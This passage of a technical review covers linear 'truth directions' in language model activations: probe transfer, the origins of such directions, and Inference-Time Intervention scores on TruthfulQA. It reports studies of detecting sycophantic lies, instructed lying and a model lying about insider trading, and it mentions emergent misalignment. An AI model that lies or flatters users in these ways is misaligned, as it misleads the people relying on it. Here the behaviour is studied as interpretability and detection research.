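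*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports even smaller cosines between directions for correct answers on ARC-Challenge (school science questions), the biology part of MMLU, and TruthfulQA. Across five models, no cosine exceeded 0.31 and most were within 0.17 of zero. School science and biology overlap, so differences in subject matter alone are unlikely to explain the low values.

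A model's own mistakes are an awkward test for a truth direction. If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may represent its answer "Sydney" as true. A perfect truth direction would classify that answer as true, even though it is labeled an error. A probe trained on such labels will probably rely on signs that the model is unsure, and being unsure of a name may look quite different from losing track of a calculation. Poulis and colleagues also distinguish the truth of statements a model reads from the correctness of answers it writes.

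### From single facts to counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues supplied the statements themselves and varied how much work a model has to do to check them. They used nine tasks:

| Task | What the model has to check |
|---|---|
| Single fact | one city is in a given country |
| Negation | one city is not in a given country |
| Conjunction | two such facts, joined by "and" |
| Short count | how many of two cities are in a country |
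| Long count | how many of five cities are in a country |
| Double count | how many of six cities are in each of two countries |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

They trained a logistic regression probe for each task at every layer of four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes for the first four tasks were nearly perfect by the early or middle layers. For arithmetic and the longer counts, true and false statements separated only in much later layers.

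A probe's accuracy on its own task was a poor guide to choosing a layer. At layer 8, the single-fact probe was almost perfect on single facts, so someone who tested only on affirmative statements could miss that it got negations backwards, with an AUROC near 0. The same reversal occurred throughout the early layers (4 to 10), where *t*_P, the vector that flips with negation, was stronger than the general vector.

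Counting caused a different kind of failure. A probe trained on the short count scored about 1.0 on its own task but 0.57 on the long count. Poulis and colleagues then varied the length of the list and trained a new probe for each length. In all four models, performance dropped when the list grew from two cities to three and fell little further at four or five. With two cities, the model may be able to check each one separately, as it would for a conjunction, but with three it may have to keep a count.

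A probe trained on the long count reached 0.82, so the model has some information about whether the count is right that the short-count direction does not capture. But Poulis and colleagues did not measure how often the models could answer such questions. If the models often failed to work out the count, they often had no judgment of the statement's truth for a direction to represent. Longer lists also make longer sentences, and the experiments could not fully separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

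Arithmetic showed a similar decline. Probes trained on problems with one operation did worse on problems with two and worse still on three, and training on two operations gave an AUROC below 0.65 on three. But at layer 25, the one-operation probe averaged 0.96 on single facts, negations and conjunctions about cities, so it transferred better to geography than to longer arithmetic. This is hard to explain if a model has a separate truth direction for each subject. It fits better with a shared direction that becomes readable only once the model has computed whether a statement is true.

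Poulis and colleagues changed the truth direction by putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For single facts, negations and conjunctions, the new direction was almost at right angles to the one for plain statements. Different wordings of the request gave directions close to one another, and replacing the colon with a full stop changed little. But when they removed the word "Answer" and kept the question, the direction was again close to the one for plain statements.

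The change appeared when the probe read a token after a cue to reply, and the question alone did not cause it. By then the model may already be preparing its answer, so the probe could be reading the coming "yes" or "no" instead of the model's earlier judgment of the statement. That would also explain why the one-operation probe's average on the three simple city tasks rose from 0.96 to 1.0 when the model had to judge correctness, since sums and city facts then lead to the same answer words. However, putting a meaningless sentence before the statement and "Answer:" after it also shifted the directions, though by less, so the cue may be only part of the cause.

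Layer also mattered in *How Context Shapes Truth*, where Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth directions for statements with and without context. Across four models, the two directions were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in the middle ones. Whether the direction appears to be shared could therefore depend on which layer researchers measure.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

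In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Zhuofan Josh Ying and colleagues argue that both sides of the dispute can be right, because a model may have some truth directions that work everywhere, some that work for one kind of statement, and others in between. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
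- empirical, such as "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes"
- logical, such as "99 < 100"
- fictional, such as "Peter Pan can fly"
- ethical, where the model calls an action wrong or not wrong

They added two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular option. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted this as a lie. They paired the lie with a case where the expert had agreed with the model's original answer and the model kept it.

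For "expectation-inverted" lying, the researchers took true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell and told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user had asked for false statements, they labelled the true ones as lies.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the others, but they scored about 0.55, close to chance, on the two sets of lies. When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the datasets, it performed well on every one.

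This recovery shows why a failed transfer does not rule out a shared direction. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in both task A and task B. In task A, the second number is 3 for true statements and −3 for false ones. In task B, the second number is unrelated to truth and has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. A mass-mean probe trained on task A points along (1, 3). On task B, the second number dominates the score, so the probe is right only about 51% of the time. Yet the first number alone classifies both tasks perfectly, and a probe trained on both could find it. The same problem occurs with negation, where training on affirmative and negated statements together recovers a direction that training on affirmative statements alone can miss.

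The joint probe in Ying and colleagues' experiment can't be detecting literal truth alone, because the labels reverse in the expectation-inverted dataset. The same true sentence counts as honest under an ordinary prompt and as a lie under the dishonest one, so a probe for literal truth would have an AUROC near 0 on that dataset. A direction that classifies statements correctly under both prompts could represent whether a statement is what the speaker is supposed to say, or it could combine several features that matter in different contexts.

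### Measuring the angle between two probes

Ying and colleagues also found that ordinary cosine similarity can make two probes look unrelated when they classify statements almost identically. The activations in their data vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions out of 8,192. A probe's weights along the remaining directions have almost no effect on its scores, but they count fully in the cosine. The researchers instead used the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

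cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_AᵀΣ*w*_B / (√(*w*_AᵀΣ*w*_A) · √(*w*_BᵀΣ*w*_B))

Here *w*_A and *w*_B are the directions of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose activations have variance 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another, and the two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 0.09)/(100 + 0.09), or about 0.998. For a typical activation such as (10, 0.1), the probes give scores of 10.3 and 9.7.

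In straight-line fits across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in the transferred probe's AUROC (*R*² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. For example, the ordinary cosine between the definitional and empirical probes was near zero, although one of them reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the other's dataset.

The near-perfect fit is less surprising than it looks, because the Mahalanobis cosine is exactly the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. One of the probes was trained on the test domain and classifies it almost perfectly, so its scores closely follow the labels. A second probe whose scores correlate with the first probe's scores must therefore classify that domain well too. The measure explains a probe's success or failure geometrically, but it cannot predict performance on a new domain without labelled examples from it.

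This weakens the argument from low cosines, because Azizian and colleagues and *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* both report ordinary cosines, which could be low even for probes that agree. Azizian and colleagues also measured poor transfer, which is separate evidence that doesn't depend on how angles are measured.

### Erasing one kind of truth at a time

If all five kinds of truth depended on a single direction, removing it for one kind should leave probes unable to detect the others. Ying and colleagues tested this with LEACE, a method from Nora Belrose and colleagues that removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict a given label. They erased one kind of truth, then trained new probes on the altered activations. Probes for the erased kind did no better than chance, as expected, while probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data. Those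 probes transferred well to some kinds of truth and failed on others, depending on which kind the researchers had erased.

This is good evidence that no single direction accounts for everything. But two kinds of truth could still share most of their signal. If one of them also has a small signal of its own along an axis with little noise, a probe could use that to classify perfectly after the shared part is removed.

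Ying and colleagues also searched for directions at the two ends of their spectrum. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe, and repeated this. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test in which the model lies about insider trading, and the next few directions also worked across datasets. After removing these and several partly shared directions, they trained probes on one dataset at a time. Most of the resulting directions were accurate on their own dataset and close to chance on the others.

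This method may find more directions than the model has separate truth features. The researchers removed directions found by logistic regression, which usually leaves part of a feature for the next probe to find, so one feature could produce several "general" directions. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is not an ideal way to erase a concept.

### Before and after chat training

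Part of the gap between sycophantic lies and ordinary falsehoods appears after pretraining, when developers train a model to act as an assistant. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. They found the same pattern in Qwen models, but only when they penalized large probe weights much more strongly.

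They suggest that this shift might explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Confirming this explanation would require a causal test, since the training could change both the model's behavior and its activations without one causing the other. Even in the base models, 0.74 is too low for reliable detection, so a monitor for sycophantic lies would still need examples of them.

### A shared direction or a sum of separate ones

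A probe that works on every task may still be combining separate signals. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in task A, but always 0 in task B. The second number is always 0 in task A and tracks truth the same way in task B. A probe with weights (1, 1) classifies both tasks perfectly, although the tasks have no truth feature in common. Azizian and colleagues found something close to this. A probe trained on all seven of their tasks performed about as well as one made by adding the weights of seven separately trained probes.

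Testing on a new type of task helps to distinguish a shared component from a sum of unrelated signals, because such a sum should not help with a task that contributed nothing to it. The 70% that Liu and colleagues obtained on unseen types of task is therefore better evidence for a shared component than the success of Ying and colleagues' joint probe, which had training examples from every dataset in the test. But the 70% is evidence only about what a probe can detect, and Liu and colleagues left it to later work to test whether the direction affects what the model writes.

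Ying and colleagues did address this question with a steering test in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and found that specific directions worked better than a general one. They took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a truth direction at layer 15 and measured the change in the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. The average change was +0.05 across 14 dataset-specific directions and −0.07 for the general direction.

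Both effects are small. If the correct answer were initially twice as probable as the wrong one, it would have 67% of their combined probability. A change of +0.05 would raise this to 68%, and a change of −0.07 would lower it to 65%. The specific directions that helped did so mainly by making the wrong answer less probable, whereas the general direction made both answers more probable, especially the wrong one. Where the wrong answer was initially more probable, steering had almost no effect.

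Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones and that only the specific ones influence the output. A general probe could then be useful for monitoring a model even if the model never uses that direction. Their test does not settle the matter, because all the questions concern facts, while the general direction also reflects sycophantic lies. Those lies may have made the general direction harmful, since the direction specific to sycophancy was even more harmful. To separate these explanations, researchers could train a general direction on several kinds of truth, without the sycophantic lies, and steer the model on questions of each kind.

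## Why training on text could produce a truth direction

Neither 2023 paper explains why a model trained only to predict text should have a truth direction. Nobody labels the training text as true or false, and a model can lower its prediction error by repeating common falsehoods as well as facts. Yet the direction does come from training, because probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found almost nothing in a model with random weights. The most detailed explanation so far is in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a model predicts the next words better if it tracks whether the text so far has been true.

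This would help if true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones, an assumption called the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most pages to also claim that the Earth is flat.

They looked for this pattern in 2,913 Wikipedia articles in which annotators had labelled the events. Only 2.1% of the events with a definite label were labelled "false", but when one event in an article was false, the chance that another was also false rose to roughly 4%. This is weak support. The effect is small, and the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate sentence such as "The army did not retreat" contains a "false" event. The result may show only that negated sentences cluster together.

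### How a false first statement changes the second prediction

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on artificial texts to test whether co-occurrence could produce a truth direction. Each text has four tokens: a subject *x*, its attribute *y*, a second subject *x*′ and its attribute *y*′. Every subject has one correct attribute, *g*(*x*). With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from the set of possible attributes.

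Suppose that ρ is 0.8, there are 100 possible attributes, and the second statement begins "Churchill's nationality is". The best prediction depends on the first statement:

| First statement | Probability of "British" | Probability of each other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| ignored | 80.2% | 0.2% |
| The capital of France is Paris | 99.8% | 0.002% |
| The capital of France is Rome | 1% | 1% |

"Rome" can only have come from a false text, in which "British" is no more likely than anything else. "Paris" almost certainly came from a true text, because a random draw would produce it only 1 time in 100.

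Using the first statement in this way lowers the average prediction error on the last token by about 0.7 bits. As the number of attributes grows, the maximum reduction approaches −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ), which is 1 bit when half the texts are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are. Ordinary training therefore favors tracking truth, though only slightly if falsehoods are rare.

### How one layer computes the signal

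The simplest model has one attention head, followed by a normalization step that divides each vector by its length. Every subject and attribute has its own coordinate on an input side of the vector and another on an output side, which determines the prediction. The head averages contributions from all the tokens so far, and the model learns only what each token contributes:

- A subject adds its correct attribute on the output side and subtracts itself on the input side, so "France" contributes Paris − France.
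- An attribute adds the subject it belongs to on the input side and subtracts itself on the output side, so "Paris" contributes France − Paris and "Rome" contributes Italy − Rome.

The contributions cancel for "France, Paris", but for "France, Rome" they leave Paris − France + Italy − Rome. Suppose the subject's contribution subtracts the subject with strength α₁ and adds its memorized attribute with strength β₁, while the attribute's contribution adds the matching subject with strength α₂ and subtracts the attribute with strength β₂. The squared length of the sum is then greater for a false statement than for a true one by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂. The model has compared the attribute it memorized with the one in the text, and the resulting vector is longer when they differ.

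The difference in length doesn't yet give a truth direction, because each false statement leaves a vector pointing a different way. No linear probe could work at this stage. The vectors for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" have the same sum as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", since both pairs contain the same four tokens. A linear probe scores each statement with a weighted sum of its vector's entries, so it gives the two true statements the same total score as the two false ones and can't score both true statements above both false ones.

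Normalization makes the signal linear. The vector also includes a fixed component of 1 that marks the token's position. With all four strengths set to 1, and ignoring what the positions add to the average, the vector at the end of the first statement has length √2 if the statement is true and √3 if it is false. Normalization divides the vector by its length, so the position component becomes 0.71 for a true statement and 0.58 for a false one. A probe on this component alone can separate true statements from false ones, whatever the country.

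Normalization also makes the next prediction less confident after a false statement than after a true one. The vector at "Churchill's nationality" is shorter after a true statement, so dividing by its length leaves a stronger signal for "British". After a false statement, the leftover "Paris" ties with "British".

This structure appeared even when every training text was true, so in the simplest model a truth direction can be a by-product of how the model stores facts, even if falsehoods don't cluster. When Ravfogel and colleagues let the model learn where to direct its attention, training only on true texts made it ignore the first statement, and no truth direction appeared. Making one text in a thousand false was enough to bring the direction back.

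### Quick memorization, then slow separation

In the main experiments, the model learned all of its parameters from texts that were 99% true, with 512 subjects and 512 attributes. It memorized the facts within 1,000 batches and at first predicted the correct second attribute even after a false statement. The truth direction emerged abruptly around batch 7,500, after about a million examples. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident after false statements.

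By the end of training, probes at the second subject had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.96 in models with at least 64 dimensions. The AUROC never exceeded 0.62 at the end of the first statement, which is where Marks and Tegmark found a truth signal in LLaMA-2. The mismatch may arise because these models had only one layer. In four of five runs with three layers, the model computed the signal at the end of the first statement and then copied it forward.

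The same two phases appeared when the researchers trained small but otherwise ordinary transformers on pairs of English sentences from CounterFact. They had paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, so the experiment shows that co-occurrence can be enough to produce a truth direction, but not that ordinary training text has enough of it.

They also tested pretrained models. In Llama-3-8B, the correct answer in the next sentence was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences about which languages people speak than after two true ones. Adding three times the mean difference between activations for true and false sentences at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more probable again. This fits the hypothesis, but a model might also continue a pattern of two wrong answers without tracking truth in general.

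Saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model from EleutherAI, let them check the order of events in a real training run. They put four factual statements in each prompt, and the probe had to tell whether the context before the last one was true or false. "Extra uncertainty" is the increase in the entropy of the model's prediction after a false context:

| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC | Extra uncertainty |
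|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 | 0.421 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see some resemblance to the two phases here, but most of the delay between them is gone. By step 20,000, correct completions had reached 75% of their final level, and the AUROC had made 77% of its total rise above 0.5. The researchers suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. They also found no sign that normalization creates the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up gradually over many layers. Large models may therefore not use the specific mechanism they describe.

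### What the small model leaves out

The artificial texts contain only one relation, so each subject has a single correct attribute. In real text, "France" goes with "Paris" as its capital but with "euro" as its currency, and the model has to select which fact to compare. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows how a small transformer can store many relations at once. A subject's vector holds a sum of all its attributes, and a later component selects the one that answers the question. This could supply the fact for a comparison, but the paper studies recall, not false statements. The CounterFact experiments also used one relation at a time, so they can't explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred from number comparisons to Spanish translations.

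Negation is a more serious omission. The mechanism detects whether a subject and an attribute belong together, and Paris and France still do in the false sentence "Paris is not in France". It therefore explains the "close association" feature better than it explains a truth direction that also works for negated sentences. To handle those sentences, a model would also need to combine the match with the word "not".

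In the small model, falsehoods are also random noise, whereas popular misconceptions are often consistent. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, where 50% would match the training data. When one false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, the correct solution got 48.8%, and the small shortfall came from differences in length. One false rule of a different design did get less probability than the correct solution, for unknown reasons. Krestnikov measured outputs, not activations, but the result suggests that a consistent false system can be as easy to learn as the truth. A direction that separated the two might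 then represent which system a text follows.

### Truthful and untruthful authors

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers an older explanation, based on who wrote the text. It proposes that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can group these sources into a truthful "persona", infer from a text whether its author belongs to that group, and continue the text accordingly. This would connect unrelated subjects, because a source that is reliable about vaccines is probably also reliable about history.

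They tested this on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. A probe given only a TruthfulQA question predicted whether the model's answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of about 65%, above chance. The model may have inferred a kind of author from the question, but the probe could also have learned to recognize trick questions.

In a second experiment, fine-tuning on true answers raised truthfulness on unrelated TruthfulQA questions from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. On a separate set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Some of the gain on TruthfulQA may therefore have come from habits that suit that test, where "no" is often the right answer.

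The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with artificial arithmetic data, in which Joshi and colleagues gave every operator a true and a false meaning. In one version, two of the four sources of the data usually used the true meaning of every operator, and the other two usually used the false one. In the other version, each source was truthful about different operators. Probes for truthfulness worked better on new operators in the first version. In a related experiment, a model extended a source's honesty or dishonesty to an operator it had never seen that source use, but only when the training data contained a group of truthful sources.

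Models can also learn which sources to rely on. In Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), *Formality is Favored*, a LLaMA-2 model trained on conflicting biographies preferred the newspaper-style version to the novel-style one 64% of the time. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, marked reliable definitions with one random string and unreliable definitions with another. Models later learned more from new definitions marked with the reliable string. Both experiments show that source cues affect what a model learns during training, but not that a truth direction represents those cues.

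### Where the two explanations differ

The two explanations overlap, since truthful authors would make true statements cluster. Both predict that a model is less likely to continue truthfully after false context. They differ mainly in the evidence the model uses. In the co-occurrence experiments, only a text's claims show whether it is false, so the model has to compare them with what it has memorized. A persona can also show through style, before the text makes any claim the model could check.

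Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying style and accuracy independently. If the model relies on memorized facts, errors should reduce its confidence in later facts equally whether they are written like an encyclopedia or like a conspiracy theorist's rant, and the rant's style should have no effect when its claims are true. If the model relies on style, its confidence should depend on how the text is written and not on whether it is accurate. Invented facts would provide another test, because the model can't check them against memory but can still respond to their style. Existing measurements of context don't show which explanation is right. Adarsh and colleagues found that relevant context usually changed truth directions more than random context did, which neither explanation predicts in its simple form.

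Role-play offers a more direct test of whether a truth direction follows the current character's beliefs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama-3.3-70B play 15 historical characters, then applied probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's data to claims that people of the period believed but that are now known to be false. On a scale from 0 for false statements to 1 for true ones, fine-tuning the model to play a character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, even though it answered as the character 98% of the time. The direction did not simply follow the character's beliefs, which is consistent with the model comparing claims with memorized facts. The characters still had some influence, since falsehoods they would have accepted scored higher than ones they would have rejected.

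Narrow training on harmful examples moved the probes further. Such training can make a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment, and in Sturgeon and colleagues' tests it raised probe scores by 0.28 for false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains emergent misalignment as a change in the character that the model plays. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. Samuel Marks also co-wrote the 2023 paper on truth directions, but *The Persona Selection Model* does not derive those directions from personas. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are also unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their account explains.

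## Inference-Time Intervention: the procedure and what it measured

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) uses truth directions to try to make a model answer more truthfully. It adds fixed vectors to the outputs of a few attention heads each time the model generates a token. Li and colleagues developed the method mainly on LLaMA-7B, from Meta's first LLaMA series, and needed only a few hundred labelled examples to find the vectors.

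### Choosing the heads and the directions

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so 1,024 heads in all, and each head outputs 128 numbers per token. Li and colleagues chose which heads to push, and which way, in six steps:

1. They broke TruthfulQA up into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each with a label of true or false. The average question has 3.2 true answers and 4.1 false ones.
2. They ran every pair through the model and saved each head's output at the last token of the answer.
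3. They trained a logistic regression probe for each head on four-fifths of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the rest.
4. They ranked the heads by this accuracy and selected the top *K*.
5. For each selected head, they subtracted the average output for false answers from the average for true ones and scaled the result to length 1. This is the direction θ.
6. They measured how widely the head's saved outputs spread along θ, as a standard deviation σ.

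The best head, in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy. Always answering "false" would have scored about 56%, because false answers outnumber true ones. Only a small share of the heads in each layer stood out, and most of the relevant information appeared in the early and middle layers.

The researchers also trained a second probe on the best head, restricting it to directions at right angles to the first probe's direction. True and false answers still had different distributions along this second direction, so even a single head seems to represent the difference between them in more than one dimension.

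ITI uses the probes only to pick the attention heads. It then shifts their activations along the difference in means, the same kind of vector that Marks and Tegmark later found most effective for flipping a model's true/false judgments.

### Adding the vector

Leaving out its other components, a layer's attention heads update the residual stream *x* to

*x* + Σₕ *Q*ₕ Attₕ(*P*ₕ*x*)

Here *P*ₕ converts the stream into the smaller space of head *h*, Attₕ brings in information from earlier tokens, and *Q*ₕ converts the result back into the stream's 4,096 numbers. The sum runs over the layer's 32 heads. ITI changes the update to

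*x* + Σₕ *Q*ₕ(Attₕ(*P*ₕ*x*) + ασₕθₕ)

For heads outside the top *K*, θₕ is zero. The number α sets the strength of the intervention, so α = 15 moves each selected head's output by 15 standard deviations. The intervention is repeated for every token the model generates, whatever method it uses to choose tokens.

Because *Q*ₕ is a linear map, *Q*ₕ(*a* + *c*) equals *Q*ₕ*a* + *Q*ₕ*c*. The whole edit to a layer therefore comes to one extra term:

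bias = α Σₕ σₕ*Q*ₕθₕ

This term doesn't depend on the text, so a developer can calculate it once for each layer and store it with the model's weights as a bias, a constant that the layer always adds. The intervention then requires almost no extra computation. *honest_llama_7B*, a downloadable version of the model, has the vectors built in this way.

The bias is the same for every question, so it carries no information about which facts to state. Its effect can still differ between questions, because later layers combine it with the rest of the residual stream.

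Li and colleagues had no theoretical argument for particular values of *K* and α, so they tried a range of both. For LLaMA-7B they settled on *K* = 48, which is fewer than 5% of the heads, and α = 15.

If true and false answers follow bell curves of equal spread, a probe accuracy of 83.3% means that their averages are about 1.4σ apart, so a shift of 15 standard deviations is about eleven times that distance. For example, if σ is 0.2 and the averages along θ are −0.14 for false answers and 0.14 for true ones, the intervention adds 15 × 0.2 = 3 and moves the average false answer to 2.86, far beyond the true ones. The multiple would be even larger in a less accurate head. Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean intervention added exactly the distance between the averages at each position, but it changed the whole residual stream, while ITI changes only a few heads.

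### Scores on TruthfulQA

In their main comparison, Li and colleagues tested ITI against few-shot prompting, which puts example questions and true answers before the test question, and supervised fine-tuning, which changes the weights to make true answers more probable and false ones less so. To simulate a developer with little labelled data, they let each method learn from only 5% of the questions, or about 41. They averaged the results over three runs.

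The researchers also applied ITI to Alpaca and Vicuna, two fine-tuned versions of LLaMA. Vicuna's developers had trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT.

| Model and method | True*informative (%) | Truthful (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Drift (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 | 0 |
| with fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 | 0.01 |
| with few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 | not given |
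| with ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 | 0.40 |
| with few-shot prompting and ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 | not given |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 | 27.8 | 0 |
| with ITI | 65.1 | 66.6 | 31.9 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 | 33.3 | 0 |
| with ITI | 74.0 | 88.6 | 38.9 | 1.41 |

On LLaMA-7B, ITI raised the main score by 13 percentage points, but few-shot prompting alone raised it by 19. Adding ITI to the prompt gained another 1.9 points, which could easily be noise, since results varied by about five points between random seeds. A developer with 41 labelled questions would therefore have improved the plain model more by putting them in the prompt than by computing directions from them.

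The gains in true*informative score were much larger on Alpaca and Vicuna, at 32.6 and 22.5 points. The paper's abstract describes Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1% as an improvement in "truthfulness", but those are true*informative scores. The mislabelling makes little difference for Alpaca because nearly all of its answers were informative, but it would matter more for Vicuna, whose truthfulness alone rose by 33 points.

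### Which directions and heads work

To compare directions, Li and colleagues split the questions into two halves, learned from one half, tested on the other, and then swapped them. They tuned the strength separately for each kind of direction:

| Direction | Strength α | True*informative (%) | Drift (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no intervention | – | 30.5 | 0 |
| random | 20 | 31.2 | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4 | 0.06 |
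| logistic regression weights | 15 | 34.8 | 0.06 |
| difference in means | 20 | 42.3 | 0.27 |

For CCS, they used labels to determine which end of the direction corresponded to true statements. Steering along the difference in means produced almost three times the gain of steering along the logistic regression weights, even though those weights are better suited to classification. Unequal pushes were a problem in Marks and Tegmark's version of this comparison, but they matter less here because each direction was used at the strength that worked best for it.

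The random direction is a less demanding control than it looks. ITI scales each push by σ, the spread of a head's outputs along the chosen direction, and that spread is probably smaller along a random direction than along the difference in means. The same α then gives a shorter push, which would explain why the random direction hardly changed the model's output. A random push that caused as much drift as the real one would better test whether any large disturbance raises the score.

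The researchers also compared selecting whole heads with two alternatives. One pushed all 1,024 heads, and the other pushed individual numbers chosen from across the heads by the size of their weights in a single large probe. Selecting whole heads worked better than either, which suggests that pushing heads with little information about truth does more harm than good.

Directions computed from half of the benchmark gave a score of 42.3, no better than the 43.5 from using 5% of it. The settings were not identical, but the similar scores support the claim that a few hundred examples are enough. An average over a few hundred activations is fairly stable, so adding more barely changes the direction.

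### Questions from other benchmarks

All of these tests use questions in TruthfulQA's distinctive style. To see whether the directions help on other kinds of questions, Li and colleagues applied them unchanged to Natural Questions, TriviaQA and the MMLU exam questions. For the first two, GPT-4 wrote plausible false answers, and the model had to rank the correct answer above the false one.

With ITI, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from about 36% to 40% on MMLU. These gains are much smaller than those on TruthfulQA, but they are some evidence that ITI does more than fit the model to one benchmark. At a minimum, the large shift in activations did not destroy the model's ability to recall facts. All three benchmarks test the choice between given answers, so they don't directly measure the accuracy of what the model writes.

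### More "no comment", and drift

At higher intervention strengths, the model answers "I have no comment" more often, so its truthfulness score keeps rising while its true*informative score peaks and then falls. The prompt instructs the model to give this answer unless it is certain, so ITI may be amplifying an instruction that the model would otherwise rarely follow.

These replies can't account for most of the improvement at the chosen settings. Dividing true*informative by the truthfulness score gives the approximate share of informative answers. For LLaMA-7B, that share fell from about 97% to 89%, so about 8% of all answers became uninformative. Even if each of these replaced a false answer, they would explain only 8 points of the 17.5-point rise in truthfulness. The corresponding figures are 9 of 33 points for Vicuna and fewer than 2 of 34 for Alpaca.

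ITI also changes the model's predictions on text unrelated to the benchmark. Li and colleagues measured this on ordinary web text with the KL divergence between predictions before and after the intervention, and with the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log probability per token. For LLaMA-7B, cross-entropy rose from 2.16 to 2.48, equivalent to a rise in perplexity from 8.7 to 11.9. For Vicuna, it rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which more than doubles perplexity, from about 14 to 29.

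The researchers call the method "minimally invasive". It changes few attention heads, but it alters the output more than that phrase suggests. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B caused almost no drift from the original model, although the researchers had mixed ordinary web text into the training to prevent it. A user who wanted truthful answers from Vicuna would also want it to keep writing well, which TruthfulQA does not test because its answers are only one or two sentences long.

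In the main comparison, ITI barely changed LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy, which went from 25.7% to 25.9%, while the share of truthful written answers rose by half. To measure multiple-choice accuracy, the researchers calculated the probability that the model assigned to each reference answer and checked whether the most probable one was true. Guessing would score about 22%.

One explanation is that ITI changes how answers begin. It may make the model more likely to open with "There is no evidence that", which often leads to a truthful sentence. The probability of a fixed reference answer depends on all its words, including many that have nothing to do with its truth. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of false statements by language models, also criticises the "strictness" of this kind of scoring. But ITI raised multiple-choice accuracy by 4.1 points in Alpaca and 5.6 in Vicuna, so it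 can also change which of the given answers the model rates as most probable.

### An automated judge

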